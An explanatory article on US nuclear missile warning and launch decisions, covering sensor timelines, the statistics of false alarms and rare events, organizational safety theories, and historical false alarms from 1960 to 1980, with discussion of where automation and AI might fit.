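# Humans, Automation and AI in Nuclear Warning and Launch Decisions: How Accurate Is Each?

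## How a missile warning becomes a launch decision

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links a state uses to detect an attack and direct its nuclear forces. One of its jobs is to tell a national leader, within minutes, whether enemy missiles are on the way, and to transmit any order to fire back. No state has ever had to do this during a real nuclear missile attack. The United States and the Soviet Union both had false alarms, which people caught before anyone launched. US commanders now want artificial intelligence in parts of the system. This raises the questions of whether a machine would judge a warning more accurately than the officers who judge it today, and whether better accuracy would justify handing the judgement over.

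Most of the public evidence concerns the United States. The American system must meet what Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, call the "always/never" requirement. Crews must always be able to launch when the president orders it, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These two demands conflict, because anything that makes a launch faster and more certain also leaves less room to catch an error.

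### From the satellite to the launch crew

If Russia fired intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States, the first sign would be heat from their exhaust plumes, detected by American infrared satellites. A large rocket's plume burns for four to seven minutes, according to *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), a minute-by-minute reconstruction by an outside expert on nuclear command. The system compares each plume with recordings of earlier launches. Other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the US Senate. The military therefore has to make the detectors sensitive enough to catch a launch without swamping the crews with irrelevant signals.

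US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, acknowledged the same point in a 2011 instruction later released under the Freedom of Information Act. According to passages reproduced in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never reduce it to zero. STRATCOM accepted more false reports of short-range missiles in a regional conflict in order to get warnings faster, but it required warning of an attack on North America to be "unambiguous". Newer rules may have replaced the 2011 text.

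Ground stations pass the satellite data to duty crews at several command posts at once: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command in Colorado; STRATCOM in Nebraska; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The crews must work out whether the signal is a missile and where it is heading, then state their confidence, which Blair says can be no, medium or high.

Officers then assess the warning in a series of conference calls. Hart and Goldwater described three levels. In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the command posts compare their information. If the NORAD commander thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and can order first steps to protect the forces. A missile attack conference brings in the president, and nobody had convened one by October 1980. The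 names have changed since then, but the calls still escalate in stages. Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, described the process to Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, as a "graduated set of activities" in which successively more senior people join. He also said that in a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably bring in the president immediately. That would shorten the intermediate stages, when colleagues have time to doubt each other's reading, in the situation where an error would do the most harm.

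The STRATCOM commander then briefs the president on the threat and the preplanned strike options. The president alone decides, and no law requires consulting anyone. Blair notes that advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, both in exercises and in real events. A president who chooses to strike reads out a code from a card to prove their identity. The Pentagon command center then turns the decision into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and sends it to the missile, submarine and bomber crews.

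Launch crews compare the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles. Knight-Boyle reports that two crews turning their keys are enough to fire the squadron, so the missiles would launch even if the other three crews refused. The crews check only whether the order is genuine, not whether the warning behind it was true, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

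STRATCOM measures how well this last stage works. Under a 2020 instruction, the services estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step needed to commit a weapon within the time limit (Hayes 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*). The results are classified, and they would show only how reliably crews can launch, which is the "always" half of the requirement, not how often an order might be based on a false alarm.

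### How many minutes, and who says so

Blair's is the most detailed public timeline for a Russian ICBM attack. The right-hand column shows who or what carries out each step.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Event | Done by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Satellite detects the plume | Sensor and computers |
| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence | Duty crews |
| 4–9 | President and available advisers join a conference | Senior officers |
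| 9–10 | Briefing on the threat and the options | STRATCOM commander |
| 10–15 | Radars detect the missiles in flight | Sensors, computers, duty crews |
| 10–17 | Deliberation | President |
| 17–17.5 | Decision and proof of identity | President, Pentagon command center |
| 18–20 | Transmission of the order | Pentagon command center |
| 20–22 | Authentication, targeting, unlocking | Launch crews |
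| 22–27 | US ICBMs leave their silos | Machines, after the crews' signal |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to launch | Submarine crews |

These are one outsider's estimates, and official figures are sparse. Hart and Goldwater put an ICBM's flight at about 30 minutes and said only that a submarine's missile could arrive sooner. They placed satellite detection "shortly after launch" and radar detection of ICBMs some minutes later, without exact times. Knight-Boyle's account takes several of its timings from Blair, so it cannot independently confirm his. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) reports that planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch sequence, which leaves at most 25 for everything before it. Knight-Boyle cites expert estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to decide,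 and Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs of having six.

The outer limits are fairly firm because they depend on how long a missile takes to fly, but the division of the time in between is much less certain. The three minutes for the duty crews and the seven for deliberation could each be off by a good deal, and a real crisis would not follow the schedule.

### Two kinds of sensor

The main technical safeguard against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor using different physics should confirm an attack. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radars detect solid objects by bouncing radio waves off them. The United States has large warning radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain. Sunlight that fools an infrared detector should not show up on radar, so agreement between the two is much stronger evidence than either alone.

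It is less clear how strictly the rule applies. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, write that the US system raises an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. That is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. Hart and Goldwater said that even ambiguous data would start the conferences. In Blair's timeline, the president joins the call by minute nine at the latest, before the radars detect the missiles at minute ten at the earliest. Knight-Boyle warns that a president might order a launch before the ground radars have reported. The accounts are consistent if "alert" means a confirmed attack rather than the first call to the White House. On that reading, dual phenomenology governs how much confidence the officers express, but nothing physically prevents a president from acting on the satellite data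 alone.

The rule also protects only against sensor faults. A failure later in the warning system can produce a false warning when neither kind of sensor has detected anything, as in June 1980, when a faulty computer chip caused American displays to show missiles that didn't exist.

Knight-Boyle points out that neither sensor can tell a nuclear warhead from a conventional one. Crews may also be unable to predict the target of a hypersonic glide vehicle, because it can change course after it leaves its rocket. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast would probably escape detection.

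### Why there is a clock at all

The need to respond to an incoming missile within half an hour comes from launch on warning, the practice of launching in response to sensor reports before any enemy warhead has exploded. ICBM silos are at fixed locations known to the enemy, so a president who waits for proof of an attack may lose some of the missiles in them. To be sure of using those missiles, the president has to decide while the only evidence is sensor data.

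The option to launch on warning came from attack planning as well as self-protection. According to the National Security Archive (2019), which publishes declassified documents, US planners wanted to strike certain "time urgent" targets as soon as warning came in, including air defenses, command centers, and missile and bomber bases. Falcone and colleagues date the formal US posture, which officials call launch under attack, to 1979, amid concern that a Soviet first strike could destroy the Minuteman missiles in their silos.

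Submarines weaken the case for hurrying a launch decision. An enemy cannot target them without finding them, and in Blair's timeline the American submarines begin firing several minutes after the first Russian warheads explode. The United States could still retaliate if the president did nothing for half an hour. Falcone and colleagues add that hundreds of silo-based missiles survived a first strike in simulations at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They favor "decide under attack", an alternative from James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD. The president could order a delayed strike, which would go ahead even if he or she were killed, and could cancel it if the warning turned out to be false.

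The objection is that surviving weapons are useless without a surviving chain of command. Hart and Goldwater warned that missiles from enemy submarines could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts early on, which is why they put so much weight on the short period before impact. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research center that works for the US government, grants that a president can always keep gathering information, but adds that in some circumstances holding back could leave the country in a graver situation. The United States has tried to protect its chain of command with airborne command posts and a "thin-line" of communications built to outlast an attack, as a brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes it. Cortino and Murphy note that experts often question whether such links would survive.

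The value of waiting for a detonation before deciding to launch depends less on how many warheads the United States would have left than on whether an order could still reach them. If it could, waiting would improve accuracy more than any improvement in the sensors. Military satellites can detect nuclear explosions, and an explosion on American soil would confirm that an attack was real, which an infrared plume alone cannot do.

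### Russia and China

Much less is public about other countries' launch chains. Saltini and colleagues describe the Russian system, like the American one, as large and decades old, with hundreds of linked parts under a single decision-maker. The time available is also similar. By Blair's figures, American submarine missiles would need at most about 25 minutes to reach Russia. One notable difference is that the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for sending out a launch order if an attack had killed the leadership.

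According to Saltini and colleagues, China's system is simpler and has no Cold War equipment for engineers to work around, so China can add new technology to it faster. These hardware differences don't show how long a Chinese leader would have to decide or how Chinese officers check a warning, so the American timings should not be assumed to apply to China.

### What a machine might take over

Nuclear warning has used computers almost from the start. In the late 1950s, the American air defense system SAGE linked warning centers through one of the first computer networks. In 1980, Hart and Goldwater wrote that warning was impossible without computers, but insisted that trained people judged the data at every step and that only people could direct a response. Saltini and colleagues report that software now merges the sensor feeds, characterizes the threat, generates an alert when the data cross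 a preset threshold, tracks the readiness of the forces, lays out options for commanders, and composes the launch message once a person has decided to launch.

A proposal to "put AI in nuclear command" could therefore refer to very different tasks. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2024) lists detecting and characterizing an attack as a single function. It helps to judge machines on the two separately, because a system that is excellent at spotting rockets may be poor at telling an attack from a test.

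| Task | The question to answer | Who answers it now in the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting | Did something launch? | Satellites, radars and their software, under operators |
| Assessing | Is it an attack, on whom, and how sure are we? | Duty crews and the NORAD commander, with software |
| Advising | What could the leader do, and what would follow? | The STRATCOM commander and other advisers, with software |
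| Authorizing | Should nuclear weapons be used? | The president |

Software that helps with the first three without authorizing anything is decision support.

Human control over a system is usually described with three terms. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any further human decision once someone has switched it on. When that action is firing nuclear weapons, this is called automated launch. If the person hesitates, is unreachable or is dead, a system with a human on the loop will still launch, while one with a human in the loop will not.

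Each label describes a single task, so several can apply within one chain. An American alert can already start automatically when a signal crosses a threshold, while a launch requires the president's order. Keeping the president in the loop for the launch guarantees that a person makes the decision, but it doesn't determine how much of the president's information at minute ten came from a machine, or whether anyone had time to check it.

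## What accuracy means when real attacks are almost never observed

Whether a machine would do better than the duty officers at any of these tasks depends on how often each gets the answer wrong. Weather forecasters can compare their forecasts with the weather that follows, but nobody can check a missile warning chain against a real attack, because no nuclear missile attack has ever happened. Decades without one prove less about the chain than one might expect. Statistics and safety engineering offer some tools for this problem. The worked examples in this section use invented numbers and do not estimate the performance of any real system.

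### Why one percentage is not enough

A warning chain can report an attack that isn't happening (a false alarm) or fail to report a real one in time (a missed attack). A single accuracy score doesn't show how often each error occurs.

Suppose one in a million suspicious signals comes from a real attack. A good detector that reports 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 harmless signals would classify about 99.99% of the million correctly. A broken detector that always shows "no attack" would score higher, with 999,999 correct (99.9999%), even though it would miss every attack.

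A useful description of a warning system's accuracy needs at least two numbers. The detection probability is the share of real attacks that the system reports, and the false-alarm probability is the share of harmless events that it reports as attacks. Both need a unit. A false-alarm probability of 1 in 10,000 per day means one false alarm every 27 years on average, but if it is 1 in 10,000 per signal and a hundred signals arrive each day, it means one every hundred days.

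The two errors can also describe a whole launch policy. Paté-Cornell and Neu (1985) proposed a way to compute the probability of an accidental strike and the probability that a malfunction would leave the United States unable to respond. Their method covers the American warning and command system under four policies, ranging from launching on warning to launching only after impact. A false alarm at the satellite is a much smaller failure than an accidental strike, because several groups of people would have to miss the error before it caused a strike.

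### The detector and its threshold

Signal detection theory, which Peterson, Birdsall and others developed in the 1950s, separates how good a detector is from how readily it sounds the alarm. Suppose a detector scores each event by how much it resembles an attack. Real attacks usually score higher than harmless events, but the two ranges overlap. Someone has to choose the score above which the alarm goes off. Lowering that threshold catches more attacks but also produces more false alarms. The detector gets better only if the two ranges overlap less, which takes a sharper sensor, better software or a more skilled analyst.

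The table shows two imaginary detectors whose scores follow bell curves. The average attack scores about six standard deviations above the average harmless event on detector A and seven on detector B.

| Detector and threshold | Real attacks missed | False alarms per harmless event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, low threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 640 |
| A, middle threshold | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| A, high threshold | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
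| B, threshold with the same misses as A's middle setting | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 700,000 |

The three rows for A describe the same machine at different thresholds. If officers performed like A at its middle threshold and software performed like A at its low threshold, the software would catch more attacks but be no better at telling attacks from harmless events. A fair test compares false alarms at the same detection rate, as the second and fourth rows do, or plots the two errors against each other at every threshold, which engineers call a receiver operating characteristic.

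Very strict thresholds can make a system miss real threats. *Networked Decision Making for Poisson Processes* (2012), a paper on networks of radiation sensors, set a threshold that kept the false-alarm probability below one in a million. The formula used to set it was deliberately conservative about false alarms, and the probability of detecting a real source became impractically small.

In missile warning, nobody knows the two curves. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) rejects the classic optimal detector for intelligence work because that detector assumes analysts already know how signals and noise are distributed. A warning crew sees plenty of harmless signals but no attacks. Even for the harmless signals, the "1 in 1,000,000" in the table comes from the extreme tail of a bell curve, and nobody could confirm it without millions of readings.

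### How likely an attack is after an alarm

A leader who hears an alarm wants to know how likely it is that an attack is under way. That is different from the detection probability, and it depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how probable an attack was before the alarm. Bayes' rule connects them. If p is the base rate, d the detection probability and f the false-alarm probability, then

P(attack, given an alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

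If one signal in a million comes from an attack, 100 million signals include 100 from attacks. The good detector from before, with d = 0.99 and f = 1 in 10,000, detects 99 of these but also gives about 10,000 false alarms. Only about 1% of its alarms, 99 out of roughly 10,100, therefore come from attacks.

Now suppose the base rate is 1 in 1,000, perhaps because a war has started. Out of 100 million signals, 100,000 are attacks. The detector raises an alarm for 99,000 of those and also produces about 10,000 false alarms. The probability of an attack after an alarm is therefore about 91%, although the detector hasn't changed.

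So an officer who doubts an alarm on a calm day and believes the same alarm during a war may be reasoning correctly both times. RAND, an American research institute, noted in a study of accidental war between Russia and the United States that analysts generally assume the risk of nuclear use is higher during a conventional conflict. But the base rate has to come from political judgement, and an error in that judgement can outweigh any improvement in the sensors. In the example, raising the base rate a thousandfold turned a probable false alarm into a probable attack. A crisis can also raise the false-alarm probability, because forces on both sides move more and crews see more ambiguous signals.

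Software also depends on a base rate, even if its designers never think about it. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* applies a Bayesian test to the detection of attacks, which first requires a usable probability. A program trained on examples of which half are attacks will tend to treat new signals as if half of them were attacks, unless someone corrects for it.

### How sure a leader should be before launching

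Whether to launch depends on how much harm each mistake would do, as well as on the probability that the attack is real. Suppose an erroneous launch causes a loss F. If the attack is real, the country suffers a loss L whatever the leader does, and waiting for proof adds a loss M, for example because the attack destroys missiles in their silos.

| | No attack | Real attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch now | F | L |
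| Wait | 0 | L + M |

If the probability of a real attack is P, launching now has an expected loss of (1 − P)F + PL, and waiting has an expected loss of P(L + M). The L terms cancel. Launching is better only when PM is larger than (1 − P)F, which rearranges to

P > F / (F + M).

If the two losses are equal, the leader should launch only when an attack is more likely than not. If a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as waiting during a real attack, the leader needs to be more than 99% sure. The alarm that meant a 1% chance of attack would justify a launch only if waiting were about a hundred times as bad as a mistaken launch. Even the 91% alarm would justify a launch only if a mistaken launch were less than about ten times as bad as waiting.

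M is easy to overestimate. It covers only the additional harm from waiting, not the harm from the attack itself, because a launch does not stop warheads already in flight. Weapons that can survive an attack make M smaller, since the leader can still use them afterwards. As M approaches zero, the threshold approaches 100%, and no realistic sensor report could justify launching before an explosion. Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that a country with survivable weapons does not need forces that "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" when warning lights flash. The strongest reason to think M is large is still that an attack might destroy the chain of command.

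The formula leaves out deterrence. It treats the probability of attack as fixed, but an enemy that expects the other side to wait might be more tempted to strike. The usual view, as described in the defense publication War on the Rocks, is that deterrence is credible only if retaliation is certain under all circumstances, including after a surprise attack. Survivable forces reduce this problem because a country that has them can promise retaliation without having to launch quickly. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) argues that states which doubt their ability to strike back will find risky forms of automation more attractive. In the formula's terms, those states believe M is large and will accept weaker evidence before launching.

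People will also disagree about F and M. Someone who counts foreign deaths fully will set F higher than someone who counts only their own citizens, and someone who sees no value in retaliation once deterrence has failed will set M close to zero. A more accurate machine would improve the estimate of P but would not resolve these disagreements.

### When two sensors share a fault

A warning system can reach a demanding threshold by using more than one sensor. Suppose that an attack has a base rate of 1 in a million and a second sensor performs as well as the first. If their errors are independent, both give a false alarm on the same event only once in 100 million. When both report an attack, the probability that it is real rises from about 1% to about 99%. However, the share of missed attacks also rises, from 1% to about 2%, because an attack now counts as confirmed only if both sensors detect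 it.

This calculation assumes that the two sensors' false alarms are independent. Suppose instead that each sensor still gives a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 harmless events, but a tenth of those false alarms come from a fault that affects both sensors, such as a bad chip in the computer that handles their data. Both sensors would then give a false alarm together on about 1 in 100,000 harmless events, a thousand times as often as if their errors were independent. The probability of a real attack when both sensors report one would fall from 99% to about 9%.

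This is a common-cause failure, and it limits how far the error rate can fall. If the same fault could affect every sensor, adding more sensors or improving each one separately would do little to reduce the 9%. Dual phenomenology removes some shared causes of error in the sensors, but not those in the downstream equipment or in the people who interpret both kinds of data. The same limit applies when an officer checks a machine's assessment against data the machine has already filtered.

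Astronomers rely on the version of this calculation that treats false alarms as independent. *SNEWS* describes a network that alerts observatories when several detectors register a possible supernova within ten seconds of each other. Its designers allowed about one false alert per century, even though they assumed that each detector would raise a false alarm every week. They calculated this as if the alarms were uncorrelated, but also began investigating whether some might be correlated.

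A system can fail even when none of its parts has broken. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, the MIT safety engineer Leveson (2019) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its legs produced spurious signals when they unfolded, as engineers expected. Its software followed its requirements, treated those signals as a landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. Leveson concludes that nobody can calculate a complex system's safety by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts, and adds that software and human errors do not behave like random component failures. If she is right, even the calculation with a shared fault is too optimistic, because it includes only the shared faults that someone has thought of.

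### What a clean record proves

Observing an error rate instead of calculating it is hard because a good warning chain should produce almost no errors. The evidence therefore consists largely of occasions when nothing went wrong.

Surgeons have the same problem with rare complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explains a rule from the statistician James Hanley. If the true risk is r, the probability of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for r gives the highest risk reasonably compatible with having seen no failures. For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n, so after 300 operations without a death, the risk could still be as high as 1%. The paper applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an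 injured blood vessel. Depending on the series, the risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

To show with the same confidence that a warning chain's false-alarm probability is below 1 in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a false alarm. At one trial a day, this would take about 82 years. One false alarm would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Software can process that many simulated warnings quickly, but a full chain of officers cannot. A simulation also contains only the situations its designers thought of.

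The trials also have to be independent and similar to the real task, which may be an even bigger problem. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined a nuclear power plant safety system that had passed all its tests. They found that assuming independence can make the assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with a high failure probability may still be very likely to pass a long series of related tests. In a companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, they describe cases where a perfect record should give an assessor less confidence than a record with a few failures. A perfect record is also what one would expect if the tests kept repeating the same easy case.

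Some statisticians object to any use of the 3/n bound in decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the clean record with everything else known about the risk, and warns that a cautious upper bound can backfire when used in a later calculation. This advice makes sense for the launch threshold because a leader needs the best estimate of the probability of attack, and a worst-case figure for false alarms would bias that estimate towards waiting. The 3/n rule is still useful for checking what testing alone has shown.

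A record from years without an attack can also reveal only false alarms, not missed attacks. Missile tests and space launches let engineers measure how well satellites detect a rocket's plume, but they don't show whether officers would recognize an attack. When a state replaces part of the chain with new software, the old record no longer describes the system in use.

### Inferring safety from survival

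Nuclear missiles have been on alert for more than sixty years without an accidental nuclear war. Treating sixty of these years as independent trials puts the upper bound on the annual risk at 3/60, or 5%. This rules out only a very dangerous system, since even with a risk of 1% a year, the chance of sixty years without an accidental war would be about 55%.

Some philosophers think that even this infers too much from the record, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave no one to record it. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) argues that the Earth's long survival does not show that planet-destroying events are rare, since observers can only exist on a planet that has survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) extends the argument to asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, and claims that historical records systematically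 understate the frequency of any catastrophe that would leave no observers.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) gives a simple model of the effect. Let P be the probability that a catastrophe happens and Q the probability that humanity survives it. Among histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in their past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). If P is 50% and Q is 10%, that share is only 9%. If Q is 90%, it is 47%, close to the true 50%. The bias is therefore strongest for events that kill everyone. A nuclear war started by a false alarm would probably leave some people alive, so the effect should be weaker here than for the disasters the argument was designed for.

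Others reject the argument. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, disputes that our inability to observe our own extinction biases risk estimates in the way that survivorship bias does. Dynomight, in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, argues that 62 years without nuclear war should modestly lower the estimated risk, by ordinary Bayesian updating. Dynomight compares the situation to juggling chainsaws for a few months without an injury. The clean record is some evidence of safety, but not enough to outweigh the strong reasons to think the activity is dangerous.

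Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly risk is 0.1% or 2%. After sixty quiet years, the probability they assign to the 2% risk should fall from 50% to about 24%. This is real evidence of safety, but it is too weak to risk a country on. The political scientist Scott Sagan reached a similar view without statistics in his chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, where he compared the Cold War to a walk across thin ice that two countries completed once.

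### Can an organization be both ready and safe?

Since the record provides so little evidence, researchers have also tried to judge safety from how nuclear organizations work. They start from what the political scientist Peter Feaver named the always/never dilemma, the conflict between ensuring that weapons always work when authorized and ensuring that they are never used without authorization. An extra lock, for instance, prevents unauthorized use but may also delay an authorized launch.

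A president who orders a launch because of a false alarm violates neither demand. The order is lawful, the crews authenticate it, and the weapons work as intended. Avoiding an erroneous launch is therefore a separate requirement. Davis (2019) comes close to adding it in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, where he urges the United States to put more emphasis on avoiding "ill-informed or unwise" use of nuclear weapons as it modernizes the system.

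Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) used once-classified records to test two theories of how organizations handle such demands. Supporters of the optimistic one, high reliability theory, accept that individuals make mistakes but think a well-designed organization can compensate, according to *High reliability organizations* (2019). To do so, its leaders must put safety first, build in redundancy, train constantly, and learn from accidents and near misses. The theory's supporters based this view on organizations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work with few disasters.

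The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in a system that has both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a problem in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Sagan thinks that large nuclear arsenals have both, and that the tight coupling is deliberate, because commanders want to be able to retaliate promptly.

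Sagan added politics to Perrow's theory. Officers and units have interests of their own, and reporting a mistake can end a career, but an organization cannot learn from incidents its members conceal. During the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, officers at a base in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them independently. During the later investigation, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out.

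His best example of redundancy going wrong concerns the warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, commanders would not know whether communications had failed or an attack had begun. NORAD installed bomb alarms at the site, and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, kept a B-52 circling overhead to check. These aircraft belonged to a force that carried nuclear weapons, and one crashed near the base in January 1968, without a nuclear explosion. Such an explosion could have silenced the radar, set off the bomb alarms and ended contact with the bomber all at once, with three apparently separate checks falsely indicating an attack.

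Both theories have been criticized. Hopkins's *The limits of normal accident theory* objects that Perrow's theory covers very few accidents and defines its main concepts badly. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that Perrow was too pessimistic because the only safety measure he considered was redundancy. Engineers can also simplify a system, remove hazards, or separate its parts so that faults don't spread.

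Dulac and colleagues are more critical of high reliability theory. One of its researchers defined a highly reliable organization as one that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. They reply that almost any dangerous organization could qualify, depending on how one counts its chances to fail. They also think the examples most often used to support the theory actually support Perrow. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling, so that controllers keep aircraft far apart and have time to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier can postpone a landing in bad weather during peacetime, but may not be able to in wartime.

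Leveson attributes the absence of disaster in nuclear command mostly to conservative engineering, with simple designs and little software in the most critical functions. That explanation gives little support for adding more technology. Podvig (2014), an expert on Russian nuclear forces, warns that even new warning radars and satellites, which seem like clear improvements, make the system more complex and create new opportunities for error.

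The dispute is hard to settle because both sides can cite the same events as evidence. When an officer catches a false alarm, a high reliability theorist can credit the safeguards, and a normal accident theorist can call it luck. To separate the two explanations, it would help to know whether a planned check exposed the error or someone happened to doubt a warning that the procedures required them to believe.

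## Case histories of false alarms and how they were caught

In the American false alarms with the best records, officers caught the error through a planned check. They compared a display with data straight from the sensors and found that the sensors had detected nothing. Luck seems to have played a larger part in catching the Soviet false alarm of 1983. An officer named Stanislav Petrov disbelieved a computer that his rules told him to trust, although experts dispute how much depended on him. American files on the 1979 and 1980 alarms include memos that officials wrote within days, while the Soviet and Russian cases rest largely on what participants said afterwards.

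### The moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, a new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland detected echoes from the moon and reported a possible missile attack. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time its echo takes to return. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds, and by then the radar has sent out many more pulses. The equipment can match the echo to one of these later pulses and calculate a distance that is far too short.

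*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the popular version, in which NORAD received signals of a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. Other retellings add that officers doubted the report because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), the official history that IDA wrote for the Pentagon, gives a much less dramatic account, in which the system predicted no impact points and both NORAD and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) treated the alarm as false. The two versions could both be true, since a computer might assign a high certainty to a detection without being able to predict a target. But the official history contains no evidence that senior officers believed the report, and it doesn't give how long they took to reject it.

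They had good reason to be sceptical of this radar. *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force study by Ray, dates the site's initial capability to 1 October, four days before the alarm. Thule had four scanning radars but no tracking radar. A tracking radar would have reduced false alarms, but the Air Force had cut it from the first phase to save money. The Air Force didn't declare the site operable, even under manual control, until 31 December. Engineers later improved the filtering to stop the moon from causing the same alarm again.

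### A simulated attack on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a mass missile attack on North America. The attack was a test scenario that had somehow entered the live warning display.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Carter in a top-secret memo, now public as part of *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The NORAD crew could not immediately tell that the attack was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon command center also received data directly from the sensors, so within sixty seconds they noticed things that could not have happened in a real attack on that scale. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches. The radars had detected no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on the way. A threat assessment conference,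 the level below the one that includes the president, judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD ruled out an attack after eight minutes, so the two accounts may give times for different events. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard.

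Accounts differ more seriously over how the nuclear forces responded. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, writes that American bombers and missiles went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered any increase in nuclear alert. Brown's version is more credible. Although he certainly wanted to reassure the president, he was writing in secret to someone who could check his claims, and he admitted in the same memo that there had been mistakes.

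The date of the best-known false alarm story from these years is uncertain. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, a former White House official who later ran the CIA, on how Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard of a supposed Soviet attack. In Gates's account, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke him at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates this to 9 November 1979, but other histories put that day's alarm in mid-morning, Washington time. Gates's story would better fit the night-time false alarms of October 1979 or June 1980.

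Investigators never fully established the cause. Early press reports blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. After four months of tests, Hartinger (1980), the NORAD commander, wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Air Force then moved software testing to a separate $16 million facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, which audits for Congress. This closed the route by which data had passed from the test system to the live one.

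### A chip that wrote twos, 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to test the lines. Each message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early hours of 3 June 1980, a faulty chip in the communications equipment began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and more eighteen seconds later. SAC called NORAD, where the crew had no sign of any launch but also could not see what their own equipment was sending out. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions at the time required this on any indication of an attack.

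Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater learned from interviews that the crews rejected the data because the sensors had detected no missiles, the display did not follow the sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers.

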